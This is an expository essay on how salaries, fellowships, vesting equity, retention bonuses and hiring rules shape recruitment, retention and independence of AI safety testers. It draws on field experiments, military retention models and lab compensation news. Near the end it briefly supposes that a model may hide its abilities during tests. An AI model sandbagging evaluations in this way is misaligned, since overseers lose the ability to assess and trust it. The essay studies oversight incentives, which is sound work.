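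Deserranno's explanation is that people inferred something about the job from the pay. She showed the same leaflets to another 6,845 women and asked some of them what they thought the work was like. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, about 40 percent of those who saw the lowest figure thought promoters did the job mainly to earn money rather than to improve health, compared with about 47 percent of those who saw the highest. Women who saw the highest figure also expected promoters to spend more of their time selling. The figure they saw did not change their estimates of the hours, the difficulty of the work or their own ability to do it.

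A small addition to the participation condition shows why this puts off committed people in particular. Suppose a candidate values the mission at *m = k × s*, where *k* is how much she cares about helping others and *s* is how far she believes the job will let her do so. A better-paid advert raises her pay by Δ*W* but lowers her belief by Δ*s*. The job becomes less attractive to her if

*k × Δs > ΔW*

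For example, suppose an advert raises pay by 20 (in thousands of dollars a year) and lowers *s* from 1 to 0.7. For someone with a *k* of 100, the job loses 30 in mission value and gains 20 in pay, so she is less likely to apply. For someone with a *k* of 0, the job gains 20 in pay and loses no mission value.

The effect also depends on how much expected pay rises. Leaflets giving average earnings raised expected hourly pay by 8 percent, while those giving the highest earnings raised it by 30 percent. The smaller increase attracted more people with little interest in health work, but Deserranno found no significant loss of committed applicants and no clear change in how people saw the job.

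The jobs in Mexico and Zambia were new too, so unfamiliarity alone probably doesn't explain why Uganda differed. The Ugandan job also combined a social purpose with a commercial one, and applicants had to guess which mattered more. Mexican development agents and Zambian health assistants sold nothing, so a better offer gave applicants for those jobs less reason to doubt the work's social purpose.

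### Whether employers can recognise commitment

More uncommitted applicants do no harm if the employer can reject them, so crowding out depends heavily on how good the selection is. Suppose a hypothetical institute has 10 committed and 10 uncommitted applicants, and its interviews pass 90 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second. Nine committed and three uncommitted people pass, so 75 percent of those it might hire are committed. If higher pay brings in another 20 uncommitted applicants, nine uncommitted people pass and the committed share falls to 50 percent. If the interviews passed only 5 percent of uncommitted applicants, the same increase would lower the committed share from about 95 percent to 86 percent.

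Employers may also get committed staff without selecting for commitment. In Zambia, being among the three most skilled candidates raised a person's chance of selection by 15 to 19 percentage points. Being among the three most devoted raised it by about 7 points in the districts with community posters and had no clear effect in the career districts. Ashraf and colleagues found that the most skilled applicants were about equally devoted in both groups, so panels in the career districts could choose largely on skill and still hire devoted people.

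BRAC hired less committed people where it had advertised high earnings, even though its guidelines favoured educated candidates who valued the job's effect on the community. When Deserranno invited the new promoters to make a private donation to a public health charity, those recruited with the highest earnings figure gave 55 percent less than those recruited with the lowest. BRAC used the same criteria everywhere, but it could choose only from the people who applied.

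The AI Security Institute's selection process seems better at measuring skill than motivation. The institute asks technical candidates for a CV and a short written statement, followed by one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. A candidate can write a moving statement about AI risk in an evening, but would find it much harder to fake a good solution to a coding test. Past sacrifices are better evidence of motivation. In Uganda, for example, promoters who had previously volunteered in health care were 13 percentage points less likely to quit. An AI employer could favour people who had done unpaid safety research, but it would lose good candidates who could not afford to work for nothing.

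### Whether committed people do better work

Deserranno found that more committed promoters in Uganda visited more households, carried out more checks on pregnant women and new mothers, and stayed longer. Over two years, promoters who had seen the highest earnings figure were 14 percentage points more likely to quit than those who had seen the lowest.

Some of those who quit probably did so because they were disappointed to earn less than they had expected. When Deserranno compared promoters with similar levels of commitment, the difference in quitting shrank by 40 percent and was no longer statistically significant. An employer that paid the higher sum would avoid this disappointment, so the Ugandan figures probably exaggerate how much a real pay rise would hurt retention.

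In Zambia, the recruits attracted by the career posters did better work than the others. They made 29 percent more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In their areas, 30 percent more women gave birth at health centres, and the share of young children who were underweight was 25 percent lower. Ashraf and colleagues attribute the difference to selection, since both groups had the same training and prospects.

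Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021), in *Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants*, ran an experiment in Rwanda that separated the effect of who applies from the effect of how hard people work. In some local job markets for primary school teachers, the advertised contract tied pay to how well pupils did, and in others it offered a fixed wage. After the teachers had started work, the researchers unexpectedly drew lots again to assign contracts to schools, so some teachers in each group worked under the contract they had not applied for.

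This second draw let Leaver and colleagues compare teachers who worked under the same contract but had applied for different ones. By the second year, performance pay raised pupils' learning by 0.16 standard deviations through greater effort, and by 0.20 when the effect of who had applied was included. Selection therefore added about 0.04, a small gain, whereas the crowding-out argument implies a loss. But the experiment varied how pay depended on results, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of a simple rise in salary.

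An AI tester's work is harder to judge than the work in any of these jobs. A supervisor can count household visits and weigh children, and an exam can measure what pupils have learned. If a tester reports that she found no dangerous behaviour, her manager may not know whether the model is safe or she stopped looking too early. Commitment may therefore matter more for testers than it did for the Zambian health workers, though an employer can rely on it less by having a second team repeat some of the tests.

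### Scientists who accept lower pay for freedom

Some researchers will accept lower pay for freedom in their work as well as for its purpose. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) studied biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts and had received several job offers. Among offers to the same person, those that gave more opportunity to take part in science, for example by publishing results, paid less. A 1999 working paper version put the difference at about 25 percent.

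Comparing different people would have hidden this trade-off. Suppose an outstanding biologist can choose between $150,000 without freedom to publish and $130,000 with it, while a weaker one can choose between $100,000 without it and $85,000 with it. If the outstanding biologist takes the freer job and the weaker one takes the better-paid job, freedom appears to come with an extra $30,000, even though both would have had to give up money for it. Stern's result depended on comparing offers to the same scientist, and it also held among jobs outside universities.

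AISI and METR may therefore be able to recruit some people for less money by letting them choose their research and publish it. An employer that withdrew this freedom would need to pay more to remain as attractive. CAISSI's decision to stop publishing research could therefore make its jobs less attractive, even though its salaries stayed the same. But biologists can build a career on published papers, whereas evaluators often work with confidential models and may be unable to publish their most important findings. The pay cut biologists accept is therefore not a reliable guide to what AI researchers would accept.

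### How far the experiments apply to AI

No AI lab, independent evaluator or government institute appears to have published a test of how pay affects applications for oversight jobs. Any estimate therefore has to come from other labour markets, which differ most from AI in what applicants could earn elsewhere.

In Mexico, applicants reported earning an average of 4,276 pesos a month in their last job. The lower wage offered was below that average, and the higher wage, one third more, was above it. A one-third rise at AISI would still leave the top of its senior technical range slightly below the lowest pay in the labs' European offices. It might persuade many people whose other offers come from universities or ordinary software firms, but few who could join a lab.

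Zambian applicants had even fewer alternatives. Just over half of the people with the required schooling were out of work or working unpaid, and about 70 percent of applicants were farmers. A government job with a chance of promotion was rare in these villages. A machine-learning engineer in London can get other jobs with good prospects, so an institute would probably have to offer much more than a vague promise of advancement.

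Dal Bó and colleagues estimated a labour supply elasticity of about 2, which means that a 1 percent rise in pay increased the number of people willing to work for the programme by about 2 percent. This figure also helps to show what an extra recruit costs. If an employer pays everyone the same wage *W* and faces an elasticity of *ε*, hiring one more person costs

*W × (1 + 1/ε)*

because the wage has to rise for everybody. With an elasticity of 2, a recruit on AISI's top salary of $195,000 would really cost about $293,000. If senior specialists respond much less, with an elasticity of 0.5, the cost would be $585,000.

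The Ugandan result probably applies best to safety jobs inside labs. Like BRAC's promoters, lab safety researchers do work that serves the public and also helps the employer sell something, and outsiders may not know how they divide their time. A committed researcher who sees an offer of very high pay and shares might conclude that the job is really about the product, or she might take the high salary as evidence that the lab values safety as much as its other research. Nobody knows which reaction is more common. A government institute is less likely to seem commercial, especially because its published reports show applicants what the work involves.

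### Paid fellowships as a way in

These experiments offer only limited evidence on whether better rewards attract people from more varied backgrounds. In Mexico, the higher wage attracted more people who already had a job or had worked in a profession. In Zambia, the career posters did not change applicants' usual occupations or the share of women, which was about 30 percent in both groups. Background matters in AI oversight partly because few people have done this work before. Someone from cybersecurity or medicine may know about dangers that a machine-learning graduate would miss, but may need several months of training first.

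Fellowships pay people to try safety research before choosing it as a career. MATS, a research training programme, gives newcomers a stipend and places them with experienced safety researchers for about three months. In Anthropic's fellowship, people from outside the company do safety research with its staff for several months. Because fellows are paid, fewer people need savings to take part. Both programmes also let future employers see how fellows perform on a real project, which is better evidence of ability than an interview.

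MATS reported in 2025 that about 80 percent of people who had completed the programme before that year were working on AI safety, a field that includes more than oversight roles. This suggests that fellows often go on to work in the field, but it doesn't show that the fellowship is the reason. MATS chooses applicants who already want to work on safety and seem good at it, and many would have found such work anyway. A fairer test would compare fellows with people who narrowly missed a place.

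Fellowship stipends have also become large enough to compete with government salaries. Anthropic offered its first fellows $2,100 a week and later raised this to $3,850. Over a full year, the later rate would come to about $200,000, slightly more than AISI's top salary, although a fellowship lasts only a few months. A rise in applications after such an increase would not show how much of the rise was due to higher pay, because interest in AI safety was growing too. Anthropic could measure the effect of pay by offering different stipends to randomly chosen groups of potential applicants, but people might reasonably object to doing the same work for different pay.

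### Barriers that higher pay does not remove

Some public programmes already have far more applicants than places. In November 2026, MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent* reported figures from NobleReach, a nonprofit that places technologists in public service. Its first intake had 250 applicants for 20 places, and later intakes had 1,300 and then 3,000 applicants. Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs the Tech Talent Project, said about 11,000 technologists had expressed interest in government work through her organisation.

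These numbers suggest that governments can interest plenty of technologists at present salaries, but they don't show how many of those people could test a frontier model. NobleReach recruits mainly young people for many kinds of technical work, and expressing interest is much easier than accepting a job. Governments could still be short of senior AI researchers even if thousands of graduates are interested.

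Anastasoff doubted that pay alone stops governments from hiring experienced technologists. She asked public managers whether they could hire an interested person within two months, and warned that slow hiring and security checks lead candidates to take other jobs. As a hypothetical example, if good candidates each had a 10 percent chance per week of accepting another offer, 43 percent would still be available after eight weeks and only about 6 percent after six months. Those who remain will tend to be people other employers did not want, so slow hiring lowers the quality of the pool as well as its size.

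Slow hiring has been an extreme problem for AISI. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates British civil service hiring, explains in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) that leading AI specialists usually expect to start work within a week of applying. British law normally requires departments to appoint officials on merit through fair and open competition, which takes longer, but it lets the Commission approve exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them.

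The Commission and AISI tested "Class Approvals", which let the institute appoint a small number of people to certain types of job outside the usual competition, under agreed conditions. Candidates must still pass technical and behavioural interviews, and AISI must report regularly on how it uses the exceptions. The Commission also publishes the exceptions it approves for senior appointments. It later increased AISI's allowance and extended the approach to other organisations, which suggests it was satisfied with the results. But its account gives no figures for how much faster AISI now hires or how many more candidates accept.

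Faster hiring can also narrow the pool because an employer in a hurry may turn to people its staff already know instead of holding an open competition. In a field as small as AI safety, this could mean repeatedly hiring from the same few labs, universities and fellowships. AISI could reduce this risk by advertising these jobs publicly, even for a short time.

Nationality rules also affect technical and policy staff differently. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. For other jobs, candidates must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example by being Commonwealth citizens or having permission to live in Britain indefinitely. An American lawyer who had negotiated model access for a lab might therefore be ineligible, while an American engineer from the same lab could apply.

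Security vetting can bar applicants from certain work regardless of pay. Counter-terrorism checks and ordinary security clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. Not every job at AISI needs vetting, so the institute could hire a researcher from San Francisco for other work. But a higher salary would not make her eligible to examine classified intelligence about how a hostile state might misuse a model.

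## Payments that reward staying: vesting and service bonuses

A higher salary helps an employer keep a good tester, but she can leave after six months and keep everything she has earned. A retention payment gives her a reason to stay until it is due, because she loses all of it if she leaves earlier.

Suppose an institute can offer either an extra $100,000 a year in salary or a single payment of $300,000 after three years. Someone who intends to stay three years should value the two about equally, but someone who plans to leave after one year would get $100,000 from the extra salary and nothing from the single payment. Retention payments therefore mostly affect when people leave, although they also make a job somewhat more attractive to applicants who expect to stay.

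Payments that reward staying sometimes only delay a departure. If an institute pays a bonus every January, a tester who would have left in September may wait four months to collect it. If others wait too, the institute may lose several people in the same week.

### How a rising share price holds people

Unvested shares are the most common retention payment at frontier labs. American start-ups usually spread a grant over four years, and new employees receive the first 25 percent after a one-year wait known as a cliff (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*).

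How strongly unvested shares encourage someone to stay depends on the share price. Suppose Dana, a safety researcher, joined a lab a year ago on a salary of $300,000, with shares then worth $800,000 that vest in four equal yearly parts. The first part has already vested. Another company now offers her $600,000 a year in cash. The table shows what she would earn each year, in thousands of dollars, if the lab gave her no further shares.

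| Year | Stay, original share price | Stay, price tripled | Leave | Gain from staying, original price | Gain from staying, price tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 900 | 600 | −100 | +300 |
| 3 | 500 | 900 | 600 | −100 | +300 |
| 4 | 500 | 900 | 600 | −100 | +300 |
| 5 | 300 | 300 | 600 | −300 | −300 |

At the original share price, Dana would earn $300,000 less by staying until the end of year 4 than by leaving now. Once the price triples, she would earn $900,000 more by staying, and a rival would have to add that much to its offer to hire her. In year 5 she has no shares left to vest, so the lab has to give her new ones or expect her to leave.

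The part she already owns also triples, from $200,000 to $600,000. She keeps it whether she stays or leaves, so it gives her no reason to stay. It may make leaving easier, because she could live on it for a while.

Dana might also come to think the lab was reckless, which would make her mission value *m* in the participation condition negative. Even if she would give up $200,000 a year to work elsewhere, the tripled shares would keep her, since 900 − 200 is still more than 600. Her manager might take her staying as a sign of commitment.

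Anthropic's share price rose in 2025. The company bought back shares from staff that year at a valuation of $61.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. By September it was worth $183 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). The share price rose somewhat less than the valuation because Anthropic also issued new shares to investors.

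### Vesting, share sales and bonuses at frontier labs

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 employees, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. A few very large packages probably raise this average. OpenAI also offers equity for oversight work. It advertised for a head of preparedness, who would deal with risks from its models, at $555,000 a year plus equity.

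In the summer of 2025, Meta hired more than 20 people from OpenAI. OpenAI responded that August with one-time retention bonuses, some worth millions (Jacobs, *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*). The Verge reported at the time that OpenAI would pay them in quarterly instalments over two years. Instalments give staff a reason to stay that a bonus paid in full at the start would not.

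OpenAI has meanwhile reduced the incentive for new staff to stay. It cut its vesting cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December, while xAI made a similar change in the summer, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the aim was to let new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before they received their first shares. That fear could be particularly strong for a new tester whose first serious finding would delay a product. If her grant was worth $2.4 million over four years, she would earn $50,000 in shares each month. If she were dismissed after five months, she would lose $250,000 in shares under a six-month cliff but keep them under the new policy.

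Anthropic's staff hold options, which let them buy shares at a price set earlier, and restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. Most of the stock units require four years of service, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. They also depended on the company listing on the stock market, so before November 2026 even long-serving staff could not count on receiving the shares.

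At the end of September 2026, holders of Anthropic options had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. The unvested $46 billion averages almost $9 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees. Few of them would lose that much by leaving, because executives and early staff hold much of the total. The options that the company gave its chief financial officer in 2024 were worth roughly $1 billion.

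Private companies also organise sales in which staff can turn vested shares into cash. Anthropic's 2025 buyback let current and former staff with at least two years' service sell up to a fifth of their shares, for no more than $2 million each. Another Anthropic sale, which began in February 2026, required only twelve months' service and had $5 billion to $6 billion available, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*. OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out $14 billion, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026).

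These sales affect retention in opposite ways. An employee with ten months' service has a reason to stay two more, but once she has sold her shares, she may have enough money to take a lower-paid job at an institute or resign without another job in hand.

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave staff a public market for their shares. They could sell 10 percent of their holdings on the first day and another 35 percent after the annual results. These limits also apply to former employees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, so they don't reward anyone for staying. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that after those two opportunities, most staff must schedule their sales in advance, and many must wait 60 days.

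Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried that large financial incentives could make it harder to retain people committed to the company's mission, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. Recruiters reportedly ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Recruiters are right to ask about this, but a candidate who wants the job can easily guess the best answer.

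### How long lab staff stay

Published retention figures cover lab employees in general. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) counted how many people hired at least two years earlier were still with the same company at the end of their second year.

| Company | Share still employed after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

The figures do not show that Anthropic's equity kept people. The Anthropic employees counted joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so nearly all of them had completed their two years before the company's valuation tripled in 2025. Anthropic was also small then, and retention at such start-ups is hard to assess because they have few employees and short histories, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention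 rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025).

Fortune (2026) uses data from the research firm Zeki to report a different measure, the number of researchers and advanced engineers a company hires for each one who leaves. At Google DeepMind this fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. The 2025 figures were 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. The ratio depends as much on how many people a company hires as on how many leave. A lab that loses 100 people a year has a ratio of 12 if it hires 1,200 and 2 if it hires 200, even though its staff are equally likely to leave in both cases.

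Both sets of figures count safety staff together with everyone else. The nearest thing to a separate count, in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* (May 2024), covers ten people who had contributed to OpenAI's announcement of safety research grants five months earlier, excluding administrative and communications staff. Only three still worked there. OpenAI had also reportedly dismissed two other safety researchers for allegedly leaking information, so a low retention rate can partly reflect dismissals. Safety staff clearly can leave much faster than their colleagues, even when the company's shares are rising rapidly, but a sample of ten people during one crisis is weak evidence about departures in an ordinary year.

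### What candour can cost

An employee who resigns in protest loses any unvested shares. She normally loses nothing by criticising the company afterwards, because she already owns her vested shares. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been putting vested shares at risk too.

OpenAI told departing employees that they could keep their vested equity, which they had already earned, only if they signed a release containing a permanent non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. This pressured employees to keep quiet but gave them no reason to stay at OpenAI, since anyone could leave with their shares by signing.

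Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he lost confidence that it would act responsibly as AI approached human abilities. Transformer reports that he gave up his equity so he could criticise the company. He wrote online that the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

Vox revealed the terms in May, and OpenAI withdrew them within days. According to NBC Bay Area, the company told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. This covered Kokotajlo, who had refused. OpenAI also promised to remove the clause from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from it unless it also bound the company.

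OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's vested equity away. The threat to do so could still have worked, because employees deciding whether to sign could not know that the company would not carry it out. Former employees of a private company who can sell their shares only in sales it organises also have a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if nobody asks them to sign anything. A public listing removes most of that pressure.

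Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested on an ordinary schedule, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He then accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of racing towards dangerous AI. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, although he still held shares in OpenAI.

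Coxon is an atypical overseer. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which models acquire their basic abilities, and moved to safety research only a week before he resigned. He said the money barely affected his decision. Giving up shares can make a critic more believable, because people rarely do it for a warning they do not mean. But if the public comes to expect this sacrifice, critics who kept their shares may seem less sincere, even when they know more.

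Neither case shows how many people stay silent because of such payments. Kokotajlo and Coxon are known because they spoke out, but a researcher who signed the release in 2023 and never mentioned her concerns would not appear in any count. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked at their companies for years and had presumably received their shares by then. They may have waited for the money or taken years to become worried.

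Some staff also speak up without leaving. In the same week, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon's concerns and put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, unless governments regulate it more strictly or labs slow down together. An OpenAI employee who monitors AI agents gave 70 percent. Both presumably still had something to lose. But a warning about the whole industry does not single out the speaker's employer or delay a particular launch, so it is weaker evidence that staff feel free to report a specific fault.

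### Bonuses for military pilots and nuclear officers

For decades, armed forces have paid people to stay, and they keep career records good enough to estimate the effect. A US Air Force pilot owes ten years of service after pilot training. When that obligation ends, airlines can offer her a well-paid job, and the Air Force can offer her an aviation bonus to stay. Recent bonus contracts paid up to $50,000 a year for three to twelve more years of service, up to $600,000 in total.

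The US Navy has a similar problem with the officers who run reactors on submarines and aircraft carriers, because civilian power companies also want to hire them. An officer can sign a contract for several more years and receive a large bonus for each, or make no commitment and receive a smaller bonus after each year served. The Navy pays more for the contract because the commitment lets it plan its crews.

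The RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US military, estimates the effect of such payments with its Dynamic Retention Model. Glenn Gotz and John McCall developed the original in the 1980s for Air Force officers. In simplified form, an officer's value of staying in year *t* is

*S(t) = W(t) + m + e(t) + β × E[max(S(t+1), L(t+1))]*

where *W(t)* is military pay, including any bonus, and *m* is how much she likes military life compared with civilian life. The term *e(t)* stands for that year's luck, such as a bad posting. The last term is the expected value of being able to choose again next year, when she will take the better of staying, *S*, and leaving, *L*. The factor *β* is slightly less than one because people care less about later rewards. She stays if *S(t)* is at least *L(t)*, the value of the civilian career she could start now.

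The last term explains why a contract has to pay more than a year-by-year bonus. Suppose an officer has an even chance of getting an airline offer next year that is worth $80,000 more to her than staying. The freedom to accept it is worth $40,000 to her today. Signing a contract that covers next year means giving up that freedom, so the bonus must include at least $40,000 to make up for it.

Researchers cannot observe officers' tastes or luck directly, so they use the career records of thousands of officers to estimate the spread of each that best reproduces how many left in each year. They then change the bonus in the model and see how many simulated officers stay. Comparing years with high and low bonuses would mislead, because the military raises bonuses when people are already leaving. The model avoids that error but depends on good estimates of what officers could earn as civilians.

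Mattock, Hosek and colleagues (2016), in *Retaining U.S. Air Force Pilots When the Civilian Demand for Pilots Is Growing*, used the model to study a surge in airline hiring. They estimated that the Air Force would have to raise its maximum bonus from $25,000 a year to between about $38,500 and $62,500 to keep as many pilots as before, depending on how strongly the airlines competed. Congress raised the limit to $35,000 that year and later to $50,000.

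### Paying people who would have stayed anyway

The Air Force cannot tell which pilots would leave without a bonus, so it pays many who would have stayed for nothing extra. If *N₀* people stay without a bonus and *N₁* stay with a bonus of *B*, each additional person costs

*B × N₁ / (N₁ − N₀)*

Suppose 60 of 100 pilots would stay for five more years without a bonus, and 70 would stay with a bonus of $250,000 each. Paying all 70 would cost the Air Force $17.5 million, or $1.75 million for each of the ten extra pilots.

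In *The Relative Cost-Effectiveness of Retaining Versus Accessing Air Force Pilots* (2019), Mattock and other RAND researchers concluded that larger bonuses were cheaper than training more pilots. They put the cost of training a fighter pilot to a basic standard at $5.6 million for the F-16 and $10.9 million for the F-22.

The same calculation is less favourable for an AI institute, which hires people who have mostly trained elsewhere. If paying $100,000 to each senior tester who stayed raised the number staying from 16 to 18 out of 20, the institute would spend $1.8 million, or $900,000 for each extra tester. That may still be worthwhile if a replacement would take a year to find and the institute would have to postpone its tests of a new model. But it could instead spend the $1.8 million on employing nine more people at AISI's top salary.

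An employer could save money by limiting retention payments to staff who have another offer, but staff would soon learn to seek offers, and some would accept one. The largest payments would also go to people willing to threaten to leave, while a devoted tester who never applied elsewhere would get nothing.

A flat bonus may not keep the most capable people either. Ana, the hypothetical tester on a salary of 150,000, valued her job at 210,000 and would have left for an offer of 250,000. A retention payment of 50,000 a year would keep her, but not a colleague with an offer of 500,000. Military bonuses have the same weakness because they vary by specialty and length of contract but usually not by individual ability. Labs, however, can give their best researchers larger grants.

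Tennessee offered $5,000 to teachers with the highest rating who stayed in its weakest schools. Springer, Swain and Rodriguez (2016), in *Effective Teacher Retention Bonuses*, compared teachers just above and just below the required rating. The bonus clearly improved retention among teachers of subjects with state tests, but its effect on teachers as a whole was uncertain. An AI institute would need a rating it could trust before offering a similar bonus. A rating based on the number of faults each tester found would favour those given the worst models to test.

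A bonus can also change how committed the remaining staff are. In RAND's model, officers who dislike military life leave first, so those who stay without a bonus tend to like it. The extra officers a bonus keeps like it less or have a better offer elsewhere. A safety researcher who has stopped looking for problems while she waits for her shares to vest is harder to spot than a bored reactor officer, whom a navy can supervise closely.

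### What AI employers could copy

The main difference is that a military contract binds the officer as well as the employer. An officer who has signed for five years cannot simply resign in the second year, and if she leaves early she usually has to repay the unearned part of the bonus. A civilian tester can give notice at any time, though her employer can then withhold a future payment or perhaps reclaim an earlier one.

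California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and METR are based, bars employers from making most workers repay money because they left, under contracts signed since January 2026. The exceptions include certain signing bonuses tied to no more than two years of service. An annual bonus for completed service, like the Navy's, is therefore a better model for AI employers than the Navy's long contracts.

US federal agencies can already pay a retention incentive of up to 25 percent of basic pay to an employee who would otherwise be likely to leave. A CAISSI tester at the $197,200 salary ceiling could receive up to $49,300, bringing her total to $246,500, just under the $253,100 limit on annual pay. That might persuade a tester with an offer from METR to stay, but it would do little to keep one with an offer from OpenAI.

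RAND's estimates themselves do not apply to AISI. The model needs data on thousands of careers, while AISI has about 100 staff, most of whom joined recently. Airlines also pay pilots on fairly predictable scales, whereas Meta offered some AI researchers hundreds of millions of dollars in a single summer. The model also treats leaving as permanent, but people in AI do come back. Lilian Weng, who once led safety work at OpenAI, left, co-founded Thinking Machines, and was reportedly rejoining OpenAI in 2026 (Axios, *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026). An institute might therefore do better to make returning easy than to pay heavily to prevent every departure.

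Any retention payment makes resigning in protest more expensive by the same amount that it rewards staying. Employers can reduce this harm by paying smaller sums more often. A tester due $120,000 at the end of the year loses all of it by resigning in November, but if she earns $10,000 a month, she loses only what she has not yet worked for. The contract could also guarantee the money if the employer dismisses her for anything other than misconduct. Otherwise, a manager who dislikes a report she wrote could save the employer $120,000 by dismissing her before the payment is due.

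## How overseers' pay affects their independence

An employer can pay a tester enough to recruit and keep her, but in a form that rewards her for not reporting faults. Salary, shares, bonuses and fees of equal value can give her very different reasons to report a fault or leave it out.

### Whether testers should own shares in the developer

The argument against giving testers equity is that a finding that delays a launch can cost them money, so they will tend to soften it. A tester can do this without lying, for example by calling a fault moderate instead of severe, or by suggesting that the company watch for it after release. Nobody appears to have measured whether equity has this effect inside AI labs.

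People who defend giving testers equity reply that shareholders also lose money if an unsafe model causes a disaster, so shares may encourage honesty. They also argue that a single finding hardly affects an employee's wealth, and that a lab that refused to give testers shares would drive good testers away.

A worked example helps to test the first two replies. Elena, a hypothetical tester, holds shares worth *S* in her lab. If she reports a fault, there is a probability *q* that the lab delays the launch, which would cut the share price by a fraction *d*. If she keeps quiet, there is a probability *r* of a disaster that her report would have prevented, and the disaster would cut the price by a fraction *D*. Reporting the fault changes the expected value of her shares by

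*S × (r × D − q × d)*

Suppose Elena's shares are worth $2 million, her report has a 50 percent chance of causing a delay, and a delay would lower the share price by 3 percent. The expected cost of the delay to her is then $30,000. If the fault has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that would wipe out 60 percent of the share price, preventing it has an expected value to her of $12,000. Her net expected loss from reporting is $18,000.

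If the chance of disaster were 5 percent, she would gain $30,000 by reporting. The two effects balance at 2.5 percent however many shares she owns, because owning more only strengthens the incentive. Shares can therefore encourage testers to report the most dangerous faults while discouraging them from reporting serious faults that are less likely to cause a disaster.

The public would want to hear about many of those faults, because shareholders bear only part of the harm. If the whole company is worth $500 billion, then by the same figures, reporting the fault costs shareholders $4.5 billion on average. But if the disaster would also do $1 trillion of damage to everyone else, removing a 1 percent chance of it saves them $10 billion on average. Timing makes the problem worse, because the share price may fall within days of a delay, whereas a disaster may come years later, after Elena has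 sold her shares.

Most findings have little effect on a tester's wealth. If a routine fault has a 2 percent chance of causing a delay that lowers the share price by 1 percent, reporting it costs Elena $400 on average, and she would probably care more about her reputation with colleagues. But a lab employs testers largely for the rare finding that should stop a launch, which is also the finding they have the strongest incentive to keep quiet about. A second tester offers less protection than usual if she also owns shares, since both would lose from the same delay.

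Executives who decide what to do about a finding may have far more at stake than the testers. On the assumptions in the first example, the possible delay would cost an executive with $1 billion in shares $15 million. If a lab took shares away from its testers but let such an executive overrule them, it would remove only a small part of the conflict of interest.

The reply about recruitment is the most persuasive of the three, but it supports replacing equity rather than keeping it. Carlsmith's warning about recruitment applied only to labs that remove equity without replacing it. Paying a team of 50 testers cash in place of OpenAI's average stock award of $1.5 million would cost $75 million a year. Cash would not give testers the same chance of becoming very rich, but a lab could instead give them units in a broad fund of technology shares, whose value would hardly fall if one model came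 out late.

A ban like Apollo's for its evaluators makes most sense for people who run the tests that determine whether a launch goes ahead, or who sign off the results. It makes less sense for a safety researcher who develops training methods and has no say over releases, because she has few chances to hide a damaging finding.

### Why bonuses for finding flaws can backfire

A lab could try to offset these pressures by paying testers a bonus for each flaw they find. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the main difficulty, which economists call the multitask problem, in a 1991 paper. When several tasks compete for a worker's time, rewarding the ones the employer can measure draws effort away from the ones it can't. If the unmeasured work is important enough, the employer may do best to pay a fixed salary with no bonus, provided the worker will put in some effort without one.

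A tester paid $500 per flaw could spend 40 hours looking for ways to make a chatbot produce rude or mildly harmful answers. If she found one every two hours, she would earn $10,000. If she instead spent those hours investigating whether the model hides its abilities during tests, with a 10 percent chance of finding something, she would earn $50 on average.

Paying more for serious flaws helps only if the difference is very large. A $50,000 reward for discovering hidden abilities would be worth $5,000 on average to this tester, half of what she could earn from minor flaws. The lab would have to offer $100,000 to make the two options equal, and someone would have to judge which flaws qualified. She would also have a reason to report one weakness as five slightly different ones.

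Overseers who are paid a bonus for each flaw they find earn no bonus for a careful search that finds none. Such a search can be very useful to a lab deciding whether to release a model, but a manager can't easily tell it apart from a lazy one.

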